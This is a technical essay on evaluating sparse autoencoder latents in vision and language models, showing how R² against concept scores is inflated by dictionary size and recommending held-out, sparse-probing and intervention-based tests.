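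After the correction, less than half of the rise remains for ResNet-50. The remaining 0.03 is close to the variation between seeds, because the correction also magnifies that variation, from a standard deviation of 0.008 in R² at ×2 to 0.025. For the ViT, the rise from ×2 to ×4 disappears, while about two thirds of the rise remains for DINOv2. Using the 5,794 test photographs instead gives similar results at ×2 and ×4, with 0.81 and 0.84 for ResNet-50 and 0.74 and 0.73 for the ViT.

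On ImageNet, most of the rise remains after adjustment. Rocchi and colleagues don't give n for ImageNet either, but the validation set alone has 50,000 images. With n = 50,000, the adjusted R² values from ×1 to ×8 are 0.64, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.77 for ResNet-50, 0.67, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.81 for the ViT, and 0.69, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.82 for DINOv2. If the regression used the training set of well over a million images, the correction is negligible. ResNet-50's rise from ×1 to ×8 would vanish only if the fit used fewer than about 28,000 images.

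All of these figures assume ordinary least squares, an in-sample R², and latents that are all active and independent. The last assumption is doubtful on CUB. A trained SAE with 4,096 latents predicted an untrained CBM's concept scores with an R² of 0.707, barely above the floor of 0.68 for noise, and the adjusted R² is 0.07. But the untrained CBM's scores are functions of the activation, so a code that reconstructs the activation at all well should predict them much better than it predicts noise. Either the SAE reconstructs very little or it uses far fewer than 4,096 latents.

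The exact fit at ×4 requires at least 5,993 of the 8,192 latents (73%) to be active. If the same share were active in the smaller dictionaries, the adjusted R² for the untrained CBM would be 0.41, which is more plausible. ResNet-50's scores against the trained CBM would rise from 0.84 at ×1 to 0.90 at ×2. The table above therefore probably corrects too much, and the true values lie between its last two columns. Counting the active latents or computing the rank of the code matrix would settle this, and either takes one line of code.

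If all latents are active, the correction also widens the gap in R² between the trained SAE and the random (untrained) SAE. For ResNet-50 on CUB, the adjusted values are 0.86 and 0.53, and the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.34. With so few photographs for so many latents, even uninformative codes get a high unadjusted R², which compresses the differences between codes. This explains some of the bird data's apparent weakness as a test. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because an untrained encoder may select the same latents for similar images and leave many others unused, in which case its correction should be smaller.

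### The sparsity and layer experiments

Two other experiments by Rocchi and colleagues use an expansion factor of ×4, which gives 8,192 latents for ResNet-50. On CUB, this dictionary size raises R² to its maximum before the experiments start.

In the first, they varied the target share of active latents from 0.12% to 10%. With ResNet-50 on the bird photographs, R² is 1.0000 at the five sparsest settings and about 0.999 at the other two. Over the same range, coverage rises from 0.15 to 0.84 and F1 falls from 0.099 to 0.074. The codes clearly change, but R² cannot reflect this. The two scores just under 1 may come from SAEs with more unused latents, since only 3.5% of latents were active at a target of 10%.

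The dictionaries for the ViT and DINOv2 have 3,072 latents in this experiment, so their R² can still vary. For DINOv2 on CUB, R² rises from 0.855 with about 4 active latents per photograph to 0.961 with about 250. The dictionary size is fixed, so added latents can't explain the increase, though denser codes may use more of the existing ones.

ImageNet shows a different pattern. R² peaks when 1.2% of latents are active and then declines, for all three networks:

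| Image network | 0.12% active | 1.2% active | 10% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.762 |
| ViT | 0.782 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| DINOv2 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.801 |

Rocchi and colleagues write that R² improves substantially as codes become denser. This is true for the ViT and DINOv2 on CUB, but on ImageNet it is true only at the sparse end. They recommend an intermediate range of 0.01 to 0.05%, but they presumably mean fractions of 0.01 to 0.05 (1 to 5%), because the sparsest setting they tested was 0.12%. The peak at 1.2% would then fall inside their range.

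One possible reason for the decline is that many ImageNet concepts are rare and their scores are roughly either on or off. A sparse latent that is off for nearly every image can match such scores better than one that is often active at varying strengths.

The second experiment compares the four blocks of ResNet-50. Deeper blocks have longer activations, so at a constant ×4 the dictionary doubles from each block to the next. The adjusted values again take n as 5,994 for CUB and 50,000 for ImageNet:

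| Block | Latents | CUB R² | CUB adjusted | ImageNet R² | ImageNet adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.717 | 0.66 | 0.182 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 0.772 | 0.65 | 0.176 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.878 | 0.61 | 0.308 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 1.000 | undefined | 0.779 | 0.74 |

Rocchi and colleagues conclude that the deepest block matches the concepts best, because early blocks encode edges, colours and textures while later ones encode more abstract content. The ImageNet results support this, since R² more than doubles between blocks 3 and 4 and the floor is low throughout. On CUB, the steady rise in R² over the first three blocks could come entirely from dictionary size, and R² for block 4 would be 1 whatever the block encoded.

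The concept activations being predicted probably also change from block to block. The paper's coverage scores compare CBM directions with SAE directions in the same space, so each block must have its own CBM. A CBM on block 1 has to rely on edges and textures, and its "black wings" score may differ considerably from the score of a CBM on block 4. To isolate the effect of depth, a researcher would need to keep the number of latents and the concept activations fixed.

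### Real reasons for a rise

Most of the rise in R² on ImageNet remains after the correction, so larger dictionaries must also produce codes that predict the concepts better. Better reconstruction is one likely reason, given the earlier bound.

Part of that improvement may come from the number of active latents rather than the size of the dictionary. Rocchi and colleagues kept the share of active latents at about 0.5%, so the number active per image grew with the dictionary. For ResNet-50, the number rose from about 10 at ×1 to about 80 at ×8, and for the other networks from about 4 to 31. A code with 80 active latents can usually describe an activation more accurately than one with 10, even with the same dictionary.

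The sparsity experiment makes it possible to separate the two effects roughly, because its sparsest ×4 codes have as many active latents per image as the ×1 codes:

| Dataset | Image network | Active latents at ×1 | R² at ×1 | R² at ×4, same number active | R² at ×4, same share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 10 | 0.655 | 0.744 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 4 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.797 |
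| ImageNet | DINOv2 | 4 | 0.694 | 0.775 | 0.803 |
| CUB | ViT | 4 | 0.731 | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| CUB | DINOv2 | 4 | 0.794 | 0.855 | 0.926 |

On ImageNet, at least 70% of the rise in R² from the ×1 to the ×4 dictionary remains when the number of active latents stays the same. Having more latents to choose from evidently helps there, and some of the gain would remain after correcting for chance fitting. For the ViT on CUB, only 15% of the rise remains, and most of the increase appears when the codes become denser.

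The ViT result is lower than the noise floor alone would suggest. If every latent were active, chance fitting alone would raise R² from 0.731 to about 0.85 as the dictionary grew from 768 to 3,072 latents. But with 4 active latents on each of 5,994 photographs, the average latent in the larger dictionary is active on only 8 photographs, so many may never be active. Denser codes would activate some of these latents and raise both the noise floor and the real signal, and these figures are not enough to separate the two.

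A larger dictionary can raise R² by splitting broad features into narrower ones. Suppose a small dictionary has one on/off latent for a group of 10 similar species, and a concept applies to only 2 of them. With 200 equally common species, that latent alone has an R² of 0.19 for the concept. If a larger dictionary replaces it with one latent for the 2 species and another for the other 8, R² rises to 1. Feature splitting can also divide a single concept over several latents, but here it creates a latent that matches the concept. Rare concepts probably gain the most from this, and ImageNet has many of them.

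### Size and single-latent matches

If larger dictionaries turn broad features into narrower ones, single latents might match concepts better as well. The evidence is mixed.

Klotz and colleagues compared dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents, using four SAE designs on CLIP activations. They kept the number of active latents at 32 at every dictionary size, except in the JumpReLU design, which has learned thresholds. The results below are matching scores after they subtracted the untrained baseline.

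On the bird photographs, the best dictionary size depended on the SAE design. R² peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK, 2,048 for TopK and 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries. For JumpReLU, R² dipped at 256 and then rose up to 4,096, although its score with one latent per concept slowly declined. On COCO's everyday scenes, where the concepts are whole objects, scores mostly kept rising or levelled off. These results therefore don't show that extra latents generally worsen the statistical match.

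Large dictionaries did worse on the test with edited images. For TopK on the bird images, the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply while the matching score was still rising. On COCO, the editing score declined in the largest dictionaries for every design except Matryoshka. Across all the SAEs tested on COCO, the editing score was almost uncorrelated with the matching score that uses several latents per concept, and negatively correlated with the one-latent version. Some of the matches in large dictionaries may therefore depend on things that often appear with the attribute, such as the background. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which agrees with the advice of Rocchi and colleagues but has firmer support.

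A study of a very different kind of network found single latents improving with size. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by being penalized for violating it. Their concepts were physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave, and they calculated these from independent solutions of the equations rather than from the network. For each concept, they took the latent with the highest absolute correlation on held-out points and averaged over concepts:

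| Equation | 128 latents | 256 latents | 512 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.855 | 0.928 | 0.964 |
| Heat | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| Schrödinger | 0.817 | 0.836 | 0.869 |

Squaring the correlation between a concept and a latent gives the R² of a regression on that latent alone, so the average concept's R² for the Burgers equation rose from about 0.73 to about 0.93. The noise floor for a whole-code regression cannot explain this rise, because each prediction uses one latent and the correlations come from 4,000 points outside the SAE's training data. Reconstruction error also fell by about two thirds for each equation.

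There is reason for caution with these figures because Patil and colleagues chose the best latent on the same points they used to report its correlation, and a larger dictionary offers more candidates. Chance alone would not produce correlations near 0.9 with that many points, but the physical quantities and the latents both vary smoothly over space and time, which makes close matches easier to find. The held-out points were also a random fifth of a dense grid, so nearly all had neighbours in the training data.

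The Burgers average of 0.964 is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the highest correlation for any Burgers concept is 0.804 at the same dictionary size and sparsity penalty. The upward trend appears for all three equations and is probably more reliable than the individual values.

The two studies need not conflict. The physics networks have 128 entries in the layer studied and depend on only two inputs, position and time. Their concepts are a handful of quantities central to the equation being solved, so extra latents may mostly refine the description of those quantities. An image network has far more to represent, so a new latent can easily capture something that none of the listed concepts describes. The physics SAEs are also much denser, with about 149 of 512 latents active at a typical point for the Burgers equation, compared with 32 active in most of the image SAEs.

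Experiments with artificial data avoid this uncertainty because the experimenters know every true feature. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 known directions, with about 60 active at a time. They trained SAEs of the same size as the true dictionary and paired learned latents with true features. For TopK SAEs, when all features were equally common, the average correlation between the strengths of a latent and its paired feature was 0.86 with 3,072 features, 0.61 with 6,144 and 0.02 with 12,288.

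In this experiment the number of true features grows with the dictionary, so it tests a harder problem rather than the effect of surplus capacity. But it shows an extreme gap between reconstructing activations and matching true features. At the largest size, the TopK SAE's latents tracked almost none of the true features, yet it still reconstructed 40% of the variance. By the earlier bound, a regression on its codes would have an average R² of at least about 0.4 for raw scores along random directions. Choi and colleagues' own method, which drops the encoder and computes the best sparse code for each input separately, recovered nearly all the features at every size, so the SAEs' training had missed information that was present in the activations.

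## Stricter versions of the test

The simplest way to make the test stricter is to report held-out R², because the regression can't raise it by fitting noise. Ideally, the SAE and the CBM should not have trained on the test images either. A CBM often gives more confident scores on its own training images, and those scores may be easier or harder to predict than its scores on other images.

### Held-out scores and penalties

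Held-out scoring on its own can make a large dictionary look worse than it is. Suppose that, with unlimited data, a linear map from 4,096 latents would explain 90% of the variance in a concept. If a researcher fits ordinary least squares to 5,994 photographs, R² will be about 0.97 on those photographs but about 0.68 on new ones, because errors in the coefficients roughly triple the unexplained variance. For a concept unrelated to the latents, the held-out R² will be about −2.2. These figures assume normally distributed latents, so they are only a rough guide to sparse codes.

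A penalty on the coefficients reduces overfitting, and researchers usually choose its strength, λ, by cross-validation. The researcher divides the fitting images into, say, five parts. For each candidate λ, she fits the regression on four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. She then refits on all five parts with the λ that did best on average, and computes R² once on the test images. If the latents are useless, a very strong penalty will tend to score best, the regression will predict roughly the mean for every image, and R² will be close to 0 instead of −2.2.

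For the bird data, both the test split and the five parts should keep all photographs of a species together. Otherwise, cross-validation will select the λ that works best for recognizing species already in the fit.

Raw activations still have an advantage, since they can go through the same procedure and may score as well or better. Kantamneni and colleagues showed this for language models using tuned probes. They add that even a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probes. If so, failing to beat the raw activation is weak evidence against an SAE, and researchers need to test individual latents.

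### Limiting the number of latents

One stricter test is to predict each concept from the best single latent, then from the best two, five and so on, and plot held-out R² against the number of latents. The curve rises almost immediately if a few latents encode the concept, and slowly if the concept is spread over many.

Take a made-up collection with eight equally common bird species, four of which have black wings. The concept activation is 1 for those four species and 0 for the others. One code has a latent that is active on exactly the black-winged birds, while another has a separate latent for each species. A regression on either full code has an R² of 1, but the best scores with fewer latents are very different:

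| Latents allowed | Code with a black-wing latent | Code with species latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Finding the best latents is harder than this example suggests. There are almost 10 quadrillion ways to choose 5 latents out of 4,096, so researchers need shortcuts. Ranking latents by their individual correlation with the concept and taking the top few can miss the best set. All eight species latents here have the same absolute correlation, 0.38, so the ranking could easily pick two black-winged species and two others, which together have an R² of only 0.5. Adding latents one at a time, each chosen for how much it adds to the R² of those already selected, avoids the problem in this example.

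Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, k-sparse probing, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained classifiers that could use at most k neurons from a language model to detect more than 100 features, such as the programming language of a file. For each feature, they first shortlisted the neurons whose average values differed most between inputs with the feature and inputs without it. For small k, they used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal subset of the shortlist. For larger k, they repeatedly refitted the classifier and kept the neurons with the largest coefficients. In both cases, they then retrained the classifier on the chosen neurons and tested it on separate data.

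Gurnee and colleagues used yes-or-no labels but note that their selection methods extend easily to continuous targets, which would include concept activations. They also examined the kinds of error a classifier made. Many false alarms with few missed cases may mean that its neurons respond to several unrelated things or to a broader feature, while many missed cases with few false alarms may mean that they represent something narrower. R² combines both kinds of error in one number.

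Separate test data matter even more when the researcher selects latents. Suppose none of 4,096 latents is related to a concept. A regression on 20 of them, picked in advance, would have an expected in-sample R² of 0.02 with 1,000 images. If the researcher instead picks the 20 that correlate best with the concept on those images, R² will be about 0.17, because she has kept the latents with the strongest chance correlations. Even if she refits the coefficients on other images, R² on the test images will still be too high if she used them to choose the latents, so she has to select latents using only the fitting set.

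SAEBench, a collection of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, applies sparse probing to SAE latents in language models. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, it averages each latent over the tokens of a text. It then selects the latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, trains a logistic regression on 4,000 texts and measures accuracy on 1,000 others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest extending sparse probing to vision models. A regression of CBM scores on a few latents would be a similar test.

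These scores can still be noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With one latent, the accuracies of two SAEs had to differ by about 0.035 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. A newer version of the test lowered this threshold to 0.004. That version both uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the penalty by cross-validation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

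Chanin also compared four very similar SAEs and found that the original test ranked them differently with one latent than with ten (a rank correlation of −0.4). Four SAEs are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a good reason to report the whole curve, since the number of latents chosen may determine which SAE ranks first.

### Two latents for signed quantities

Patil and colleagues had a specific reason to use two latents. Latents in their SAEs can't be negative, but many physical quantities can, so an SAE may need one latent for positive values and another for negative ones. They predicted each quantity from the latent with the highest positive correlation, then added the latent with the most negative correlation. They also tried 20 random pairs. The R² values for random pairs below come from subtracting the reported average drop:

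| Equation | One latent | Opposite-sign pair | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Burgers | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Convection, easy | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Convection, hard | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Schrödinger | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The paper reports an improvement of 0.05 to 0.15 from the second latent, but the improvement for the hard convection equation was only 0.03. It also reports that random pairs lowered R² by up to 0.60, though the average drop for each equation was between 0.13 and 0.23.

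R² drops with the random pairs because they replace the selected latent instead of adding to it. Adding a predictor to a least-squares fit can't lower R² on the points used in the fit, and Patil and colleagues fitted and scored their regressions on the same points. The comparison therefore shows only that one carefully chosen latent predicts better than two random ones. A better control would keep the first latent and add a random second one.

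The improvement from adding the opposite-sign latent is too large to be ordinary chance fitting, since a useless extra latent would add only about 0.00025 to R² with 4,000 points. But other parts of the procedure may exaggerate it. The points were held out only from SAE training, so the latents were selected and scored on the same data. The single-latent score also uses the latent with the highest positive correlation, even when the most negative one correlates more strongly. In those cases, using the most negative latent alone would have produced some of the pair's improvement.

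### Human labels and edited images

Limiting the number of latents doesn't help if the CBM's "wing colour" score partly reflects the bird's species. Klotz and colleagues avoid the CBM by comparing latents directly with human annotations. For birds, they use labels for individual photographs instead of one set of labels per species.

The MATCHScore procedure selects up to three on/off latents per label by default. For a label such as "striped belly", it first finds the latent that best matches the labelled photographs, giving more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching every case. It then sets aside the photographs that this latent covers and looks for the latent that best matches the rest. It stops early if another latent wouldn't improve the result. The MATCHScore is the F1 of the combined prediction, averaged over all the labels.

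MATCHScore selects and scores latents on the same images, so it has the inflation described above. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE should remove much of it, because the untrained SAE's latents are equally able to match a concept by chance.

For every SAE design, using up to three latents gave better matches than using one. When the procedure could select up to 20 latents from a TopK SAE, half of the 312 bird attributes needed five or fewer. All the designs still scored well below linear classifiers trained on the original activations, so the individual latents recovered only part of the information about the attributes.

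The number of active latents also mattered. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, matching on the bird photographs was best with 16 or 32 active and fell sharply with more. In Rocchi and colleagues' experiments with ViT and DINOv2, R² on the same dataset rose as codes became denser. The experiments differ in other ways, but one would expect this contrast if denser codes preserve more information while spreading it over more latents.

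A latent can match a concept well but still depend on the object's surroundings in the image. For "sports ball", Klotz and colleagues found a latent for which the four images that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, including one with no visible ball. They test for this dependence with edited images and call the result TAPAScore.

Each edit of a bird image removes one attribute, such as a solid breast, and adds another, such as a spotted one. The group of latents matched to each attribute gets +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. The score is the average for the added attribute minus the average for the removed one:

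TAPAScore = Δadded − Δremoved

Suppose there are ten image pairs. The "spotted" group switches on in six of them and never switches off, so Δadded is 0.6. The "solid" group switches off in five and on in one, so Δremoved is −0.4. The TAPAScore is 1.0, out of a maximum of 2. For the everyday scenes in COCO, the edits only remove objects, so Δadded is set to 0 and the maximum is 1.

The final test sets contain 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. People checked every scene pair, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs, so some apparent failures of the latents may be due to faulty edits.

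On the bird photographs, unlike on COCO, better matches tended to go with higher TAPAScores across SAE designs and dictionary sizes. Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups of latents matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. These groups switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. They call these rates low, but 21% is high enough to make individual bird pairs hard to interpret.

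The annotations also limit the test. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded strongly to birds with orange underparts. It had captured the colour but not its location, and it would have looked better if the vocabulary had no separate labels for upper and lower parts. For "striped breast", some of the labels were wrong.

A random baseline is still needed when the concepts come from human labels. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarize satellite images and compared the latents with published maps of land cover and other concepts. For vectors from one source, 88% of latents aligned with at most one of 20 groups of concepts, and most aligned with none. The typical entry of the original vector aligned with 12. An SAE with a fixed random decoder showed the same pattern, so the pattern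 doesn't show that training the decoder made the latents more interpretable. Benson and colleagues attribute the pattern to sparsity. Training the decoder did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained.

### Testing latents by using them

A latent can match a concept perfectly even if the network never uses that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see how the network's behavior changes.

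Makelov and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model completes these sentences and found that three attributes matter: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

Knowing those attributes lets researchers build a supervised dictionary. Its vector for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding one vector for each attribute to the overall average approximates a sentence's activation. This approximation has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, so it is a realistic standard for what an SAE could achieve on the task.

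The first comparison tested approximation. Makelov and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how strongly the model's output still favored the right name. They also kept only what the reconstructions missed, to see whether the output no longer favored that name. Older-style SAEs with a size penalty did well when trained on sentences from the task, but not when trained on general web text.

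The second test measured control over the model by editing its activations. To change "John" to "Mary" with the supervised dictionary, a researcher subtracts one vector from the activation and adds another. With an SAE, she removes one latent and adds another, choosing the pair that brings the activation closest to that of a sentence with the desired name. The edit succeeds if the model then makes the same prediction as it does with the real activation from that sentence.

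If an SAE had one latent for every combination of the three attributes, swapping one latent would replace all three at once, and the edit would succeed even though the SAE had not separated them. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. Latents for whole species would create the same problem in the bird data.

The older SAEs were clearly worse at control than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on the task. Two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, were competitive with it, especially when the researchers could choose any latents that worked. Choosing latents by how well they matched a human description was harder. SAEs with a decoder frozen at its random starting values did much worse, which is useful because predicting concepts from the codes by regression doesn't use the decoder.

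The third comparison tested interpretability by matching the inputs that activate each latent with sets of inputs defined by the attributes. Many latents had an F1 above 0.8. Makelov and colleagues describe this part as exploratory.

These tests take more work than a regression and depend on choosing the right attributes in advance. Their sentences also follow a rigid template. A version for birds could use the average activation for black-winged birds to build a supervised direction, then check whether swapping SAE latents changes the network's species predictions in the same way. It would need labels that don't simply follow species, or the supervised direction would have the same flaw as the CBM.

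Tests that intervene on latents can fail as well. Two tests in SAEBench delete the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. Chanin found that, with 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. Researchers need to check that any replacement for R² can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one.

### What to report with R²

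A reader who wants to interpret an R² needs:

- the number of images in the fit, n, and the number of latents, p, which together determine the noise floor;
- the number of latents that are active on at least one of those images, and the average number active per image;
- the images used to train the SAE and the CBM, to fit the regression and to compute the score, including whether the same classes appear in the fit and the test;
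- the type of penalty, how the researcher chose its strength, and whether she rescaled the latents first;
- the R² of each concept, along with its variance;
- the R² of an untrained SAE with the same design, dictionary size and number of active latents;
- the R² of the raw activation, with the same images, targets and method of choosing the penalty.
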